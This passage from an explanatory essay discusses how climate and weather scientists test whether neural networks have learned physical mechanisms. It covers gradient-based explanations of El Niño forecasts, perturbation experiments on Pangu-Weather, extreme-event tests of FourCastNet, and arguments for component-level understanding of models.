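The network with 100 positions seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler would have done. It also predicted more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a whole ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Choosing between these networks by accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one further from Newton's law.

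It isn't surprising that the other network contained the force. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's acceleration is approximately

$$\frac{r_{\text{next}} - 2\,r_{\text{now}} + r_{\text{previous}}}{\Delta t^2},$$

so a network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two must in effect calculate it. Restricting the inputs can therefore push a network towards a mechanism, but the researchers chose this restriction because they knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. They expect such a network to cope better with unfamiliar situations, though they present this as speculation.

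### Pushing a physical model of El Niño

A more direct test of an explanation is to impose the pattern it identifies on the physical system and see whether the predicted outcome follows. Nobody can do this to the real Pacific, but Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, did it to the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified set of physical equations for the tropical Pacific and the air above it. They trained networks on 10,000 simulated years to forecast sea-surface temperature in the eastern equatorial Pacific. All three of their architectures explained more than 95% of the variance in forecasts made ten months ahead.

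The experiment needs a direction, meaning which inputs to raise and which to lower together, and contribution maps don't supply one. For the model $x_1 - x_2$ at the point (1, −1), integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives both inputs a score of 1, because each adds 1 to the output. But raising both inputs by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

Hui and colleagues start instead from the gradients at all $n$ training inputs $z_j$ and average their outer products:

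$$M = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(z_j)\,\nabla f(z_j)^{\top}.$$

This matrix has a row and a column for every input. The entry for a pair of inputs is positive if they usually push the output in the same direction and negative if they usually push it in opposite directions. The explanation for an input $x$, with $\mu$ as the average state, is

$$e(x) = \frac{M^{1/2}(x-\mu)}{\lVert M^{1/2}(x-\mu)\rVert},$$

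where $M^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, that gives $M$ when multiplied by itself. The formula emphasises the parts of the current anomaly to which the network is generally sensitive. For $x_1 - x_2$ it gives the direction (1, −1), along which the output changes fastest.

The team rated explanations by four scores, each with a best value of 1. Sensitivity compares how fast the output changes along the pattern with the fastest possible change. A second score, which they call attribution, measures how well the part of the anomaly that lies along the pattern reproduces the forecast by itself. Robustness is the average cosine similarity between the pattern for one input and the patterns for the 1% of training inputs nearest to it. Coherence measures smoothness:

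$$S_c = \frac{e^{\top}A\,e}{e^{\top}D\,e}.$$

Here $A$ has a 1 for every pair of neighbouring grid cells in the same field, and $D$ counts each cell's neighbours. A constant field scores 1 and a checkerboard −1. For a convolutional network's forecast of the strongest El Niño in the test data, ten months ahead, the scores were:

| Method | Sensitivity | Reproduces the forecast | Robustness | Coherence |
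|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient outer product | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The high robustness and coherence are weak evidence that the method describes the network well. If $M$ were the identity matrix, which contains no information about the network, the explanation would be a rescaled copy of the anomaly map. That copy would probably score well on both measures, because ocean fields are smooth and neighbouring inputs resemble each other. The robustness score also doesn't measure stability across re-trainings. The team trained five convolutional networks from different seeds but averaged their scores, which doesn't show whether the patterns agreed. The pattern did change with the architecture. For a vision transformer, it had patchy artefacts with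 no obvious physical meaning, and its coherence was only 0.34.

The convolutional network's pattern included a deeper layer of warm water along the equator and a shallower one in the southeastern Pacific. The equatorial part fits an established theory that warm water builds up there before an El Niño and drains away during it. Hui and colleagues suggest that the southeastern part may be specific to the Zebiak–Cane model.

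To test the pattern, they started ten runs of the physical model from randomly chosen states. In each run they nudged the model nine times over three months, until the pattern was as strong as it had been before the chosen El Niño, and then let it run freely for ten months. Nine runs ended between 4.33 °C and 4.59 °C above normal and the tenth reached 3.16 °C, compared with 4.45 °C in the original event. Nudges towards the La Niña pattern produced temperatures 1.46 °C to 1.86 °C below normal in all nine completed runs. Weakening the pattern before the original events made them milder and eventually reversed them.

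This is much better evidence than a familiar-looking map, because the physical equations produced the events. But the nudges also changed things correlated with the pattern, because the team chose ones that resembled the model's natural variations to avoid impossible states. Suppose the pattern contained only a proxy for the real cause, with the same variance as the cause and a correlation of 0.9 with it. The least unusual nudge that raised the proxy by one unit would also raise the cause by about 0.9 units, so the El Niño might follow even if the proxy had no effect. The experiment therefore can't show whether the southeastern part of the pattern has any effect. Changing that part while holding the equatorial part fixed would be a better test.

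The network's contribution is also uncertain. The team tried pushing the model towards the average state before the strongest 10% of events, which requires no network. In the La Niña experiments, this cooled the ocean about as much as their network-based method did, although the network-based method produced the most warming in the El Niño experiments. Because the networks learned from the Zebiak–Cane model's output, the result applies to that model and may not hold in the real Pacific.

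### Disturbing a weather model

Scientists can also disturb a forecasting network directly and compare its response with known dynamics. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, a network trained on global weather data from 1979 to 2017. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any real day, and corrected the network's drift so that this state would stay constant. Then they added one local disturbance at a time:

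| Disturbance | Response |
|---|---|
| Steady heating of tropical air by 0.1 °C a day | Large waves spread from the tropics to higher latitudes over 20 days |
| A trough of low pressure at the western end of the North Pacific storm track | Storms with realistic fronts developed and moved downstream |
| Low pressure at mid-height, with no wind to balance it | Air flowed inwards, turned clockwise and within about six hours blew almost along the pressure contours |
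| A low-pressure area over the subtropical Atlantic | A hurricane formed if the low was deeper than about 5 hPa, but not if the air was dry |

The heating experiment bears directly on the Seattle forecasts, because waves of this kind carry El Niño's influence to North America. The effects of disturbances spread outwards from their source, as they do in the atmosphere. Hakim and Masanam had expected every disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevents that. An attribution map of one forecast would not show how the effects spread over time.

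They acknowledge that the agreement is mostly qualitative. They compared the responses with theory and earlier studies but did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. Storms that look right can also be wrong in detail. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) examined Pangu-Weather's forecast of Hurricane Lee and found the storm noisy and unrealistic. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports that storms in two AI models often looked convincing but deviated from the physical balance between wind and pressure, particularly near the centre.

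Small disturbances allow a more exact comparison. Weather scientists use adjoint models to calculate how a physics-based forecast would respond to a small change in each starting value. A neural network's gradient is closely related to this calculation (Higgs, 2026). In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Doyle and colleagues (2025) compared the two for storm Xynthia and found agreement. This is better evidence than a gradient map for the Seattle network would be, because they could check their map against one calculated from physical equations instead of against a general expectation. However, they compared only one storm, and gradients describe only small changes.

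### Conditions missing from the training data

To distinguish $f$ from $g$, a scientist needs a case with a larger anomaly and a known outcome. One way to get such cases is to leave the most extreme events out of the training data and test on them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this by training a version of the weather network FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones. It could not forecast the strongest ones, though it might have if it had learned the physics of storms from weak hurricanes. Their paper, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, concludes that AI models need new ways of learning before they can reliably warn of the rarest storms.

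This result is compatible with the hurricanes in Pangu-Weather. Hakim and Masanam started from unfamiliar conditions, but their network had seen hurricanes in training, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data. Despite the failure, FourCastNet may still have learned some of the physics of weak storms. Strong storms may depend on processes that hardly matter in weak ones, and no network could learn those processes without examples.

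The Seattle team could run the same kind of test by leaving out the strongest El Niños. The real record contains only a few, so a failure on one of them might be bad luck. Climate model simulations could supply many more.

### Understanding the parts of a model

The tests above compare a network's inputs with its outputs. In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O’Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that climate scientists should also understand the parts of their networks. They define instrumental understanding as knowing how well a model performs, statistical understanding as knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs, and component-level understanding as knowing which part of the model is responsible for a success or a failure. Attribution maps provide statistical understanding.

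Climate modellers often have this kind of understanding. In the 1990s, several models implied that the ocean carried heat northwards in the Southern Hemisphere, away from the pole. Researchers suspected that the models' clouds were at fault. When they replaced the modelled effect of clouds on radiation with observations, the calculated heat flow turned towards the pole. More recently, a model called CESM2 became unstable in a simulation of the last ice age. Going back to an earlier version of its cloud physics solved the problem and revealed that the newer version had wrong values for the concentration of cloud particles.

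O'Loughlin and colleagues found comparable cases in machine learning. One weather network became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. It used Fourier transforms, which represent data as waves on a flat, repeating grid and so don't suit the poles of a globe. Its developers replaced them with the corresponding functions for a sphere, and the forecasts remained stable for up to a year. A map of the important inputs is unlikely to have shown that the transform was the problem.

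In another case, researchers gave a network a built-in layer that forces its outputs to conserve energy and water. A network without the layer was more accurate in the training climate but less accurate in a climate 4 °C warmer. A third network, which was only penalised during training for violating the conservation laws, also did better than the unconstrained one in the warmer climate. O’Loughlin and colleagues accept that good performance doesn't require the built-in layer, but they prefer it because scientists then know why the outputs obey the laws.

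O'Loughlin (2026), in *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, bases the argument on counterfactual questions. Scientists who understand a model's components can test, for example, whether an instability would persist if they changed one module. This helps them tell decision-makers when to trust the model and why.

Supporting a claim about mechanism also requires answering what-if questions, but about parts of the climate rather than parts of the network. In a physics-based model, the two kinds of question are closely linked because the model's parts represent parts of the climate, as the cloud component represents clouds. A Fourier transform represents nothing in the atmosphere, so understanding its role helps to repair the network but doesn't show that the network has learned how El Niño works.

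A component that researchers discover after training may also fail to recur when the network is re-trained, whereas a conservation layer does the same job whatever the seed. In one network that generates pictures, researchers found groups of units that produced trees, and switching those units off removed the trees. With another seed, the network would probably use different units to produce trees, or divide the task among them differently. To claim that networks generally learn such a component, researchers would have to find one with the same role in each re-trained network.

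Component-level understanding is also hard to achieve. O'Loughlin and colleagues recommend that climate scientists build their own networks or help to build them, but many teams lack the expertise. They add that close collaboration with the builders, or comparison projects designed to diagnose components, could serve instead. Even in physics-based models the parts interact, so nobody can trace every error to a single part. O'Loughlin and colleagues also concede that a reliable statistical relationship is sometimes more valuable than knowing how a single component works. None of their machine-learning examples shows how an ordinary forecasting network computes something like an atmospheric wave.

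### When a good record is enough

A forecaster could reply that only tested reliability matters. Weather services can check their forecasts every day, and thousands of good results justify trusting a network that nobody understands. Preferring the right mechanism could even make forecasts worse. The orbit network that fitted ellipses was more accurate than the one that calculated forces, and the network without conservation laws did best in the familiar climate. This reply is convincing for next week's weather in ordinary conditions.

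It is much less convincing where results are scarce. The strongest cyclones are rare, and nobody can check a forecast for a much warmer climate until that climate exists. FourCastNet's failure shows that training on ordinary weather may not prepare a network for extremes. Tests on simulated climates can extend the record, but their value depends on how far scientists trust the simulations.

Reliability also can't show whether a network has learned how El Niño affects Seattle, because that depends on what it would forecast if the ocean were different. The Seattle team could test this fairly easily by doubling the tropical Pacific anomaly in a climate model, letting the other oceans adjust, and giving the resulting temperature maps to several re-trained networks. They could then repeat the test with the anomaly reversed. If the networks' forecasts changed as the climate model's Seattle winters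 did, that would be evidence about the networks' computation that none of the team's attribution maps could provide.
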